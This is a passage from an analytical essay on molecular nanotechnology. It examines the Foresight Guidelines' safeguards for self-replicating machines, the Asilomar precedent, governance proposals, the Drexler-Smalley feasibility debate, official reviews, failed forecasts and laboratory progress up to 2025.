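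The vitamin architecture makes the machines depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature. An escaped machine might carry a small supply, but it can't make more by copying itself. If each new machine needs one dose and the escaped machine carries ten, it can have at most ten descendants, however fast they copy themselves.

An expiry date gives much weaker protection. At the copying speed Drexler assumed, even a one-day limit would in theory leave enough time to build more than a million tonnes of new machinery. Every copy would also have to inherit the original date unchanged. If each new machine started its own one-day count, the population would never expire.

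These safeguards could fail if the machines evolved. A copying error might remove a machine's need for the vitamin, and its descendants would inherit the change. Living things evolve partly because many errors in DNA have only small effects, so some altered organisms survive and a few do better than their parents.

The drafters wanted to prevent this by encrypting any plan that a machine carried, so that one wrong character would turn the whole decoded plan into nonsense. A mutant would then fail to build anything, leaving no working variants for natural selection to favour. This is more realistic than another rule in version 3.7, that all copied information should be free of errors, because no copying process is perfect. But it depends on the kind of encryption. Many common methods scramble a file in short blocks, so an error might ruin only one part of the plan and leave the rest readable.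 If that part described a safety device, the mutant might still work without it.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the Guidelines and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses. He also thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious".

Freitas and Merkle listed 137 design properties of replicators, and Jacobstein described each as a possible point of control. All three thought that enough overlapping safeguards could make a replicator "arbitrarily safe". That would follow if the safeguards failed independently. Five safeguards that each fail once in a hundred escapes would all fail once in ten billion. But if one escape in a million involves a mistake that disables all five, such as the wrong design file going to every machine in the tank, that mistake accounts for nearly all the risk. A sixth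 safeguard would help very little if the same mistake disabled it too.

Biologists had already tried a safeguard like the vitamin. In the 1970s the microbiologist Roy Curtiss developed a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed chemicals it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory. The strain was much safer for genetic experiments, but it was delicate and awkward to grow, and researchers went back to sturdier strains as the safety rules relaxed. A nanotechnology company would likewise be tempted to drop a broadcast signal or an expensive vitamin if it slowed production.

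### What an attacker could leave out

Someone who wants machines to escape and multiply can store the plan inside each machine instead of broadcasting it. He can leave out the expiry date, the encryption against mutation and the audit trail, a record of copying that version 3.7 also required. A careful designer adds these safeguards, so leaving them out takes no extra work and may even save some.

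The vitamin could give him more trouble. If he started from somebody else's safe design and important parts of it really depended on an artificial material, he would have to redesign those parts or find a way to make the material. Removing the safeguards would not enable a machine designed for a tank to survive outside it, so he would also have to add everything else that a free-range replicator needs, above all the ability to digest whatever it meets.

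The rules could therefore slow a thief, particularly if the stolen instructions were encrypted and the machines needed a supplier's vitamin, but they would not stop a capable group working from its own designs. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil makes the same point about biology, where ethical guidelines have worked well for decades but "would not restrict a would-be bioterrorist".

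### The recombinant-DNA precedent

The drafters relied on voluntary compliance because they thought it had worked in genetics. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Reynolds (2003), a law professor who took part in the Monterey workshop, describes what followed in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. Paul Berg had begun work involving tumour viruses and *E. coli*, but he agreed to defer his experiment because other scientists feared that it might create an infectious cancer. In 1974 leading researchers published a call for a moratorium on the most worrying experiments, and most of their colleagues observed it. The following year they met at Asilomar to work out detailed guidelines.

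The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned the results into official rules in 1976. The feared epidemics didn't happen, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules. Many private companies voluntarily submitted their experiments for review.

Reynolds called this the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century and attributed its success to "soft law", meaning professional habits and expectations. A scientist's colleagues can notice misconduct that a government inspector would never see. He also warned that very strict rules can protect people less than moderate ones, because officials hesitate to impose them. American regulators had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances in workplaces, partly because the law required such strict limits.

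But the precedent was partly compulsory, because university biologists needed NIH grants and the NIH could make its rules a condition of the money. The Foresight Institute had no comparable power over anyone. Jim Von Ehr was the president of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Merkle and Freitas. His company was the first to support the Guidelines, and he urged grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow them before paying for advanced work.

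The precedent also concerns accidents rather than abuse. While Western biologists were following the Asilomar rules, the Soviet Union was using the new genetic techniques in its secret weapons programme. Reynolds wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse, so the success of the biologists' rules is weak evidence about the danger he thought most important.

### Treaties and immune responses

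The drafters were wary of treaties for the reasons Drexler had given against bans. They argued that a perfect ban could avoid the risks, but that one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. In 2000 they wrote that such a ban "would" have this result, and in 2004 that it "could". Jacobstein added in version 6 that non-state groups might not be party to any agreement, and that carbon is much easier to obtain than the materials for a nuclear bomb.

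If a ban fails because one developer in ten thousand ignores it, a voluntary code must fail too, because far more developers would probably ignore it. The drafters' best answer is that a ban makes law-abiding developers stop, while a code lets them stay ahead and work on defences. This works only if they already have a lead.

The penalties in the Guidelines depend on the same lead. The drafters wanted to restrict the means of development to "responsible actors" who had accepted the rules, and to deny patents, technology and markets to those who refused. This threat could work if the responsible actors owned the best technology, but a country with its own assemblers could ignore it.

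Jacobstein was more open to agreements than the earlier drafters. He wrote that it was wise to avoid an unnecessary arms race. He thought treaties might become easier to verify as sensors improved, at least while the inspectors had better technology than the people they inspected. He also noted that international cooperation had partly succeeded in limiting nuclear weapons. But the participants as a group did not endorse any treaty.

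He conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. He therefore proposed monitoring and an "immune system" that could find and disable hostile replicators, which amounts to an active shield. He accepted that skilled attackers might turn such a system against what it protected, and expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. The safety rules therefore still require the defence Drexler proposed in 1986, and its problems of control and false alarms remain unsolved.

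A shield might also break the first rule. Like Marlow before him, Kurzweil predicted in his reply to Rothblatt that defensive machines would eventually have to copy themselves. Jacobstein hoped that replicators under strict outside control could provide the defense. But if machines need a broadcast signal to copy themselves, so that an escaped one can't, an enemy could also stop the defenders from copying by destroying the transmitter.

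### Putting one organisation in charge

The Guidelines left many companies and countries free to develop the technology and asked each to behave well. In 2003 Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed much tighter control. People everywhere would have their own nanofactories, but a central authority would decide what the factories could make. Design software would let people invent new products within limits, and built-in protections would stop them from tampering with the machinery.

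This is close to Drexler's plan for distributing limited assemblers, with a sealed factory in place of the assembler. It addresses his worry that people who can't get the technology legally will develop their own. The authority could also refuse to approve the manufacture of ordinary weapons, which the Guidelines largely leave out.

The plan works only if no unrestricted factory exists elsewhere. The Center argued that a single development programme would be safer than several, because each additional one would add another opportunity for theft and another competitor in an arms race. Somebody would therefore have to build the factory first and then dissuade or prevent everyone else from building another. Offering cheap factories might dissuade most people, but probably not a government that wanted weapons the authority wouldn't approve. The authority would then have to either accept a rival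 or stop it by force.

Locks on mass-market products have a poor record. The film industry encrypted its DVDs in the 1990s, but by 1999 programmers had worked out how to copy them and published the method. Breaking the lock on a nanofactory would be worse, because its owner might use it to make more unlocked factories. The designers could require the authority's permission for every product and have the factory destroy itself if anyone opened it. But they would have to protect millions of machines in private hands, and a single failure might let unlocked factories multiply. Reynolds's case against military secrecy also applies to a closely guarded programme, since outsiders can find faults in open work before the product spreads.

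Rothblatt objected that the Guidelines prohibited all replication in the open, even by machines that might save lives after a disaster. She proposed a different monopoly, in which a treaty would create an organisation called IntelRep and give it the exclusive right to make self-replicating machines. Her model was Intelsat, through which countries jointly owned a network of communications satellites. Every country would receive at least a small share of IntelRep and could buy more, and the organisation would fund itself by selling products. Its members would prosecute anyone within their borders who broke the monopoly.

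Shared ownership would make IntelRep less threatening than a monopoly owned by one country. Rothblatt also wanted everyone a dangerous technology might affect to consent to it, directly or through representatives. Yet she suggested bringing the treaty into force with only a few signatures and starting work at once, before most of the world had agreed. The laboratories she proposed would compete with one another, and the profits would encourage managers to take risks. Intelsat could tolerate such risks because a failed satellite would, at worst, lose money.

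### Rules for machines that nobody could build

Rothblatt also objected that nearly half the Guidelines concerned self-replication, which the Guidelines described as unnecessary and unlikely. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an unlikely activity can still need detailed rules if mistakes could be very serious. Governments need such rules for plutonium, for example, even though most people will never handle it.

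James Lewis, who maintained the Foresight Institute's website, raised a more basic objection, calling escaped assemblers "a red herring" (Lewis, 2009). He pointed out that the biologists at Asilomar had needed to show that they could safely use an existing technique, while self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away and most scientists doubted it. No work due in the next decade or so depended on rules about escaping replicators. He thought the focus on copying machinery distracted people from the harder question of how the intelligence controlling it would behave. In the same journal issue, Rothblatt (2009) still wanted to adapt parts of the Asilomar rules to self-replicating machines, which she believed people would need to colonise the galaxy.

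The drafters themselves had doubts. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, written for a conference talk on the Guidelines, Jacobstein's first question was whether they were justified in asserting that assemblers were theoretically feasible.

Reynolds offered the best defence of writing rules early. He observed that Congress tends to learn about a new technology from alarming news stories and then legislate in a hurry. Careful thought beforehand could protect against bad laws. Freitas and Merkle report that the Guidelines helped to shape an amendment to a 2003 nanotechnology bill, in which the House of Representatives asked for a study of self-replicating machines, their release into nature and possible defences.

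Freitas and Merkle were too gloomy when they complained that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The law also kept a study of responsible development that mentioned self-replicating machines and defensive technologies. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) includes the proceedings of a workshop held for that study in March 2005. The Guidelines had helped to put the subject on an official agenda, a modest achievement.

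The guidelines had less success with the industry they were meant for. Jacobstein admitted that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". Companies that made coatings or fine particles had little reason to sign a document about replicators, especially one that might make customers associate their products with grey goo. The Foresight Institute also joined the international committee that sets nanotechnology standards. David Forrest, who represented it there, reported in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* that after three years the committee had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

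Writing the rules took little more than some workshops and the time of a few dozen people. It is harder to judge whether they would have worked, because nobody has been able to break them. Zyvex promised not to release machines that it did not know how to build, whereas Berg gave up an experiment that he could have carried out.

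## Whether assemblers are possible, and what exists in 2026

People who call assemblers possible can mean at least four things: the machines would break no law of physics; engineers know a route to them, with each set of tools able to build the next; the machines, including the crude early ones, would repay the cost of building them; or the machines are close. Drexler's plan for a leading force needed all four claims to be true, because racing to build assemblers makes sense only if physics allows them, someone can reach and afford them, and they are not a century away.

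Supporters often used evidence that assemblers were possible to support predictions of when they would be built. In *A Time to Prepare* (2005), Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that general-purpose molecular manufacturing "appears to be inevitable" if the theory worked, and noted that nobody had found a problem with it. He then immediately gave dates for its arrival, the latest being 2020. A theory that has survived criticism may well be sound physics, but that is poor evidence of how long engineers will need. Some critics made the opposite mistake and treated the lack of a known way to build assemblers as proof that they were physically impossible.

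### Fingers, water and chemistry

Chemists raised most of the objections years before the best-known debate. For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the science journalist Garfinkel (1990) took Drexler's drawings to chemists at MIT. Robert Silby told him that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in the drawings. Garfinkel added that a lone atom sticks to almost anything, and an assembler's arm might not have enough energy to release it. He also doubted that one arm could grip many kinds of molecule, because a protein can usually hold only one or two.

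Drexler replied in the same issue. He wrote that everything vibrates and machines work anyway, so the question was how much a given part would move. He admitted that he had sometimes implied that assemblers would handle single atoms, but said they would usually handle reactive groups, and a typical operation might add three atoms to an object and remove one. The arm would not need to grip every molecule, because it could pick up specialised tools that all had the same handle.

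Another MIT chemist, Rick Danheiser, had objected that some of Drexler's structures could not exist. One of them resembled cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms whose molecules start reacting with each other at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler answered that the rings react because they bump into each other, and a machine would hold them apart. By Drexler's account, Danheiser agreed when they spoke by telephone.

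Garfinkel thought such exchanges could never settle anything, because if he proved one structure unstable, Drexler could propose another. Garfinkel was right, but the same reasoning limits what Drexler could show. Drexler conceded that nobody would ever build the particular devices he described, because engineers lacked the tools in 1990 and would have better designs by the time they had them. His designs could support a claim about physics, but they didn't show how to build any of the devices. He compared his work to the British Interplanetary Society's calculations in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. Those calculations were right, but reaching the Moon took three more decades and a superpower's budget.

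The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon we would see Drexler's robots and answered "never".

Smalley's argument starts from the fact that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it. He had explained this to Pescovitz four years earlier in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Ten or twenty atoms take part in a typical reaction, and each can move in three directions, so a machine might have to control as many as 60 motions. If it needed a finger for every atom, the fingers would not fit, because they are made of atoms themselves and the space is only about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem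 is that the fingers would bond to the atom they were carrying and fail to release it.

These objections rule out a machine that holds every atom separately, but Drexler had not proposed one. Bonds to neighbouring atoms already hold most atoms in a solid object in place. The machine has to bring one reactive group to the right spot at the right angle, and its designers have to choose a reaction in which the group binds more strongly to the object than to the tool. Smalley had come close to accepting this in 1997, when he told Pescovitz that a finger could not do the job alone, but that if it had a catalyst or an enzyme on the end, "then I think you can do it".

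Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with the three letters that followed. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that assemblers no more needed "Smalley fingers" than enzymes do. Smalley used the comparison to raise a new objection, that enzymes work in water and so can't make anything that water would destroy, or materials such as crystalline silicon, steel and titanium. He argued that an assembler with enzymes for tools could make only the sorts of things living creatures make, and that one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

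Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was too strong. Chemists had been using enzymes in almost dry organic solvents since the 1980s, and manufacturers grow diamond films from hot gas without any liquid. Drexler said in June 2004, in a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse his argument about water.

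Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He accepted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Researchers can test this by drawing up a list of reactions and trying them. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a list for diamond, with nine kinds of molecular tool and 65 sequences of reactions that would build diamond structures and more of the tools. Their list is a serious answer to Smalley, but they checked the reactions by computer simulation, and nobody has carried out the full set in a laboratory.

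Both men also claimed more than they had shown. Drexler wrote that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but hardly anyone had tried to test it by experiment. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. The lack of a strategy is good evidence that nobody knows how to build an assembler, but it is not evidence about whether one can be built. The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley now agreed that assemblers could use something like enzymes as tools, but left out his view that they could then work only in water.

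### Heat and surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones did not support Drexler's designs, but he did not think Smalley had decisively refuted them. Jones's own objections are in the notes to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's 2015 review that the charity evaluator GiveWell published with extracts from its interviews. He thought advocates had seriously underestimated the constant jostling from heat and the strong attraction between surfaces at the nanoscale.

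The effect of heat is easy to estimate. An arm wanders about its target like a weight on a spring, and its typical error is

x = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness, meaning how much force it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. Suppose an operation fails if the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off in one direction, which is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The error rate then depends enormously on stiffness:

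| Stiffness of the arm | Typical error | Chance of missing by more than 0.1 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton per metre | 0.064 nm | 1 in 8 |
| 10 newtons per metre | 0.020 nm | 1 in a million |
| 25 newtons per metre | 0.013 nm | 1 in 100 trillion |

If each operation places one atom, the middle arm would misplace nearly a thousand atoms while building a billion-atom assembler, and the stiffest would probably misplace none. So Silby's objection doesn't rule out mechanosynthesis if engineers can make the arm stiff enough. But the calculation covers only errors from heat, not those from tools that change shape or molecules that react in the wrong way.

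It also leaves out surfaces, which are harder to calculate. In a part a few nanometres wide, a large share of the atoms are at the surface. Clean surfaces attract each other strongly, and their atoms may shift or form bonds where the designer wanted a gap. In 2008 Jones wrote that "we have no idea" whether complex rigid machines could survive at this scale, even if made of diamond. He suspected they might work only in a vacuum at low temperature, in which case they would have almost no economic importance.

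In an interview with Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler addressed the need for a vacuum by describing systems inside a gas-tight wall, with every molecule sorted and tested before it enters. Makers of computer chips already do much of their work in vacuum chambers, and their products work outside them. A factory that had to be kept very cold would cost more to run, but it might still be worthwhile for expensive products. Jones's objection is much stronger against grey goo than against a nanofactory, because a replicator operating in the open would have to take in mud, leaves and water without letting any of it reach the machinery.

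Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single atoms with microscopes, thought Smalley had misunderstood Drexler's central idea. He gave Drexler credit for it, since experiments had shown that mechanical force alone can drive the chemistry of a single atom. But Drexler had chosen his materials cleverly in *Nanosystems*, and Moriarty could not see why anyone thought the same methods would work for practically every element.

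Nobody has shown that a machine can't build some stiff materials by mechanical placement. The case for a route to such a machine is weaker, because advocates disagreed about where to begin. Freitas and Merkle wanted to go straight to diamond, using scanning microscopes, while Drexler preferred to start with "soft" machines of protein or DNA. Jones also favoured soft machines, but told GiveWell's interviewer that the transition from them to hard ones was completely unclear, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

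Drexler proposed a first machine that would work like a three-dimensional printer and build with biological molecules in liquid. By his own description, it would position things only to about a nanometre, because its parts would be too soft for finer work (see the table on stiffness). It therefore could not place small molecules accurately enough to build the stiff arm that would replace it. That would require an intermediate machine, which nobody has made.

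### What the official reviews concluded

Three reviews of the question appeared between 2004 and 2015. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote the most dismissive, a joint report published in 2004. They assigned fears of runaway replication to "the realm of science fiction" and said they had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. They repeated both of Smalley's finger problems and cited the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who doubted that such a small machine could manage the energy its reactions would absorb and release.

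The report's assessment is thin, covering the subject on two pages. The machine it describes, which picks atoms out of its surroundings and makes any object at all, is not what Drexler analysed in *Nanosystems*. The report also claims that he had retracted his position on grey goo, although he had argued only that industry had no need for such replicators. It says most scientists believed a self-replicating nano-robot was impossible. Its own milder verdict, that making one was "well beyond the current state of knowledge", was a correct judgement about the route to such a machine.

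The US National Research Council examined the question in 2006 at the request of Congress. Its committee gave four pages to the feasibility of manufacturing by controlled chemistry and identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but declined to rely on them. It judged that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems. It placed the work outside both ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. The closest comparison it found was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket.

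The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theoretical models. Drexler later complained that the report's summary left out this recommendation, and he claimed that leading figures in American nanotechnology had pressed for a negative finding. Advocates and critics each tended to quote only part of the committee's conclusion, which was that the theory had no identified flaw but did not allow reliable predictions.

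Open Philanthropy called its own review shallow, meaning that it had limited the time it would spend. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford, and two of the five people he interviewed were Drexler and Phoenix. He found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible in principle, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the five thought some version of it was plausible. They disagreed much more about when it might arrive. The other three interviewees, who were not campaigners for the technology, all expected dangerous versions to arrive later than Drexler and Phoenix did.

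They also thought the technology was very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government built the machines in secret. Drexler explained that observers would first see stiffer structures and mechanisms with more moving parts. These early signs fit poorly with the abrupt breakthrough he had described in 1986, but they give outsiders a way to judge how close the technology is.

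### The forecasts

Drexler was more careful about dates than some of his followers. In 1986 he expected assemblers within ten to fifty years. In 1992 he gave Eisenhart a sequence of steps. The first was a crude device that could grip molecules, which several laboratory researchers had told him would take a few months. Turning it into a capable system might take five years. That system could then build machines with a hundred moving parts, which would build more complex ones. The steps added up to fifteen years, but he said he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number".

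He was bolder about computers. In a 1993 forecast recorded by Elon University, he expected molecular-sized devices around 2015 that would let a million 1993 supercomputers fit in a pocket. A good 2015 phone was roughly as powerful as one of those supercomputers.

Phoenix and Treder gave the firmest dates. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (The Kurzweil Library, 2003), Phoenix says there is "very little doubt" that the technology will arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. The Center's usual forecast was that it might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) reported that the Center had recently made these dates about five years later. The Center was then five years old, so it expected the breakthrough to take about as long as it had when it started. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*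 (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help combat poverty and clean up the environment.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers in 10 to 50 years | None yet; the period ends in 2036 |
| Drexler, 1992 | Steps adding up to 15 years, with little confidence | Wrong |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecular-scale computing around 2015 | Wrong |
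| Phoenix, 2003 | Within 30 years, perhaps 10 | Ten years was wrong; 30 years ends in 2033 |
| The Center, 2003 to 2006 | Likely by 2015, almost certain by 2020 | Wrong |
| The Center, revised by 2008 | More plausible than not by 2020, almost certain by 2025 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Useful molecular assembly by the 2020s | Not so far |
| Smalley, 2001 | Never | Nothing contradicts it, and nothing could confirm it |
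| Jones, 2004 | No synthetic life better adapted than nature's for at least 20 years | Right |
| Drexler, 2014 | Hard to rule out within 10 years of starting a well-funded programme | Untested, since nobody started one |

The sceptics did better, but it is easy to be right by saying that a difficult machine won't appear soon. The Center's two failed forecasts, which both used the phrase "almost certainly", are more informative. If the phrase meant a probability of 95 per cent, each forecast implied only a one in twenty chance of what actually happened. The second forecast mostly repeated the first with new dates, so the Center made the same large error twice.

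Treder wrote in 2008 that unless there was reason for urgency, the Center's other positions might be of only academic interest, at least for a long time. He also declared that the Center and its allies had apparently won the argument over feasibility. He was encouraged that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", but this change of opinion, even if he was right about it, was not progress toward building an assembler.

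### What people have built

Scanning microscopes have come closest to mechanosynthesis. They move a very sharp tip across a surface and sense individual atoms by a small electric current or by the force on the tip. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used one to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. They worked at about four degrees above absolute zero because xenon bonds so weakly that the letters would have drifted apart if they had warmed up.

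Later researchers learned to move atoms that do form strong bonds. In 2003, the year of the Smalley debate, a team at Osaka University reported using mechanical force alone to lift single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. In 2008 a group with some of the same members did something similar at room temperature, exchanging atoms between the microscope tip and a layer of tin. They wrote "Si", the symbol for silicon, with twelve silicon atoms in an hour and a half. At that rate of seven and a half minutes per atom, building a billion-atom assembler would take about 14,000 years, rather than the 1,000 seconds Drexler assumed.

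Automation has made such work faster and possible on a larger scale. In 2016 researchers at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of about 8,000 missing chlorine atoms on a copper surface. A computer moved the gaps, and about 99 per cent of the moves succeeded. The computer can check a memory like this and correct the failures, but the same error rate would soon ruin a block of material, because later layers would bury the mistakes.

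The most directly relevant result of 2025 came from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that works on mechanosynthesis. A persistent problem with scanning microscopes is that nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. The company's researchers attached specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to image the tip. They then repeatedly used the same molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off it. Removing a hydrogen atom at a chosen spot is one of the basic operations on Freitas and Merkle's list. The next steps are harder, because a builder must also add carbon or silicon, recharge the used molecules and keep going for several layers.

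Atom placement is already useful in quantum computing, where a handful of atoms can be enough. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, reported a quantum processor based on two clusters of phosphorus atoms in silicon, one of four atoms and the other of five. Its engineers use a microscope tip to remove hydrogen from chosen patches of a silicon surface, and phosphorus from a gas then settles in the gaps without being carried there by the tip. The process is slow, but it is practical for the company because nine correctly placed atoms are valuable in a processor, as they would not be in a car or a house.

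DNA machines are much faster to produce, because they assemble themselves in liquid by the trillion. Chemists choose the sequences of the strands so that they fold into a planned shape. In 2018 a group at the Technical University of Munich built an arm 25 nanometres long on a DNA platform and used electric fields to swing it in milliseconds. The arm carried dyes and small particles, but it did not form chemical bonds to make a new object, and its position was uncertain by nanometres.

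Other researchers have made DNA structures that copy themselves. In 2017 a team at New York University reported small rafts of DNA tiles that doubled in number with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and produced over seven million copies in 24 cycles. The rafts closely resemble von Neumann's automaton on the lake, because they copy a pattern using ready-made tiles supplied by the experimenters and can't make the tiles themselves.

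A few molecular machines build other molecules in a set order. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring that travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids one after another and joins them into a chain. Each amino acid took about twelve hours to add, whereas a ribosome, which does this job in cells, adds fifteen or more a second. The polymer-making "assembler" that chemists announced in 2020 is even further from Drexler's idea, since it is a cluster of soap-like molecules with no arm and no program.

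Designed proteins, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as the starting point, have improved the most, largely through AI. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein shapes. In 2025 Baker's group reported AI-designed enzymes that split a type of chemical bond in several steps. The same year, a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed an enzyme that carries out a simpler reaction about 30 times a second. The group designed it by calculation, without the long rounds of laboratory evolution that earlier designs had needed.

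AI has also begun to control microscope tips. In 2020 German researchers had a program learn by trial and error how to peel single molecules off a surface without breaking the tip's contact with them. This could make atom placement more reliable, but the microscope still limits how fast the program can work, and the program can't produce a reaction that the chemistry doesn't allow.

| Device | Speed | Accuracy | What an assembler would still need |
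|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope writing in silicon atoms (2008) | 7.5 minutes per atom | Only some tips worked | Building upwards, and about a billion times the speed |
| Chlorine-gap memory (2016) | Minutes for 64 bits | About 1 move in 100 failed | Strong new bonds in three dimensions |
| Hydrogen removal from a tip (2025) | One atom at a time | Repeatable, over small numbers | Adding atoms and renewing the tools |
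| DNA arm (2018) | Milliseconds per swing | Within several nanometres | Much greater stiffness, and chemistry at the tip |
| Leigh's chain-building ring (2013) | 12 hours per amino acid | Makes the intended sequence | A program that can change, and reuse of the machine |
| Weizmann enzyme (2025) | 30 reactions a second | Specific to one reaction | Control over where the reaction happens |

No device in the table combines speed with precise placement, and none can make its own parts. The microscopes have a stiff arm that weighs billions of times more than the things it moves. The DNA and protein machines are small and cheap enough to make in bulk, but they are soft. Drexler's route depends on soft machines building stiffer ones, and no one has yet demonstrated that step.

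In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published what its supporters call the first known attempt to set out a complete experimental path to a working nanofactory. It appeared 39 years after *Engines of Creation*, which shows how much of the route was missing when Drexler and his followers were arguing about when the technology would arrive.

### Why there are no assemblers

Assemblers in the modest sense are probably possible, since ribosomes already build molecules by following a program and nobody has found a law that would stop engineers from doing the same with other materials. Impossibility, the simplest explanation, is much more plausible for the ambitious versions. A machine that builds almost anything, or one made of diamond gears that works in a pond, may well be impossible for the reasons Moriarty and Jones gave.

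Drexler blamed a lack of organised effort, arguing in 2003 that separate science projects could not produce a working system, just as assorted research on metals and fuels would not get anyone to the Moon. Funding figures partly support him. According to Open Philanthropy, the American government planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015, without any focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

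Drexler told Eisenhart in 1992 that a handful of people could make impressive advances in about a year with relatively inexpensive equipment. He said the first commercial instruments would take a few years and a few million dollars, which investors could easily provide, and every later step would pay for itself. If he had been right, the lack of a government programme would hardly have mattered. The start-up Zyvex had a wealthy founder who believed in the goal, and MIT Technology Review described the company as intending to build Drexler's assembler, but it ended up selling microscope equipment and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes.

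This counts against the economic claim as well as the timetable. *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, draws on the ideas of the writer J. Storrs Hall to suggest that the American economy could eventually be 160 times its present size. But companies depend on profits from intermediate products, which have mostly been too slow or too specialised to pay for the next stage. That weakens Drexler's premise that benefits at every step would keep the technology advancing.

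Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is so hard. People invested in the technique after Eigler's success with xenon, but the funding dwindled when the advances they hoped for did not follow. On this view, the difficulty partly caused the shortage of funds. Jones also rejected the complaint that nobody had worked on the problem, because many laboratories had been studying surfaces, clusters and the movement of single molecules, all directly relevant to Drexler's designs. He did accept that American science, being competitive and specialised, discouraged grand visions.

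Supporters also blamed American officials for redefining "nanotechnology". The National Nanotechnology Initiative covers the control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes many coatings and powders. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were paying for Drexler's vision while the industry had much more modest aims. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), national policy excluded molecular assembly altogether.

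The fear of grey goo gave officials and scientists a reason to avoid assembler research. Smalley, who had campaigned for the national programme, worried that talk of dangerous nanobots would threaten public support for it. He ended his last letter to Drexler by saying "You and people around you have scared our children", after reading school essays in which nearly half the pupils assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. A young researcher who read this in American chemists' leading magazine would have hesitated to apply for money to build an assembler.

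But the redefinition and the stigma can't explain the lack of progress towards assemblers before them, or outside the United States. The national programme began in 2000, the year of Joy's essay, and by then Drexler's cheap early steps were already overdue. Eisenhart reported that Japan's trade ministry had committed $185 million to nanotechnology in 1991, and that a second Japanese agency was paying for attempts to build complex structures atom by atom. Drexler admired the Japanese for setting ambitious long-term goals. They did not build an assembler either, although their projects were not designed as the single engineering programme he wanted.

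The stigma also attached much more to the goal than to the tools. Researchers in DNA structures, protein design and scanning microscopy won grants and prizes throughout the period, and any of them could have reported a machine that built a stiffer machine. But stigma may have prevented someone from combining the work of these fields.

Unexpected difficulty therefore best explains why the early forecasts failed, because it accounts for what happened at Zyvex and in Japan as well as the slow progress of well-funded neighbouring fields. Nobody can say how much difficulty remains, because there has been no focused programme, and no one has tested Drexler's claim that ten years of serious effort might be enough.

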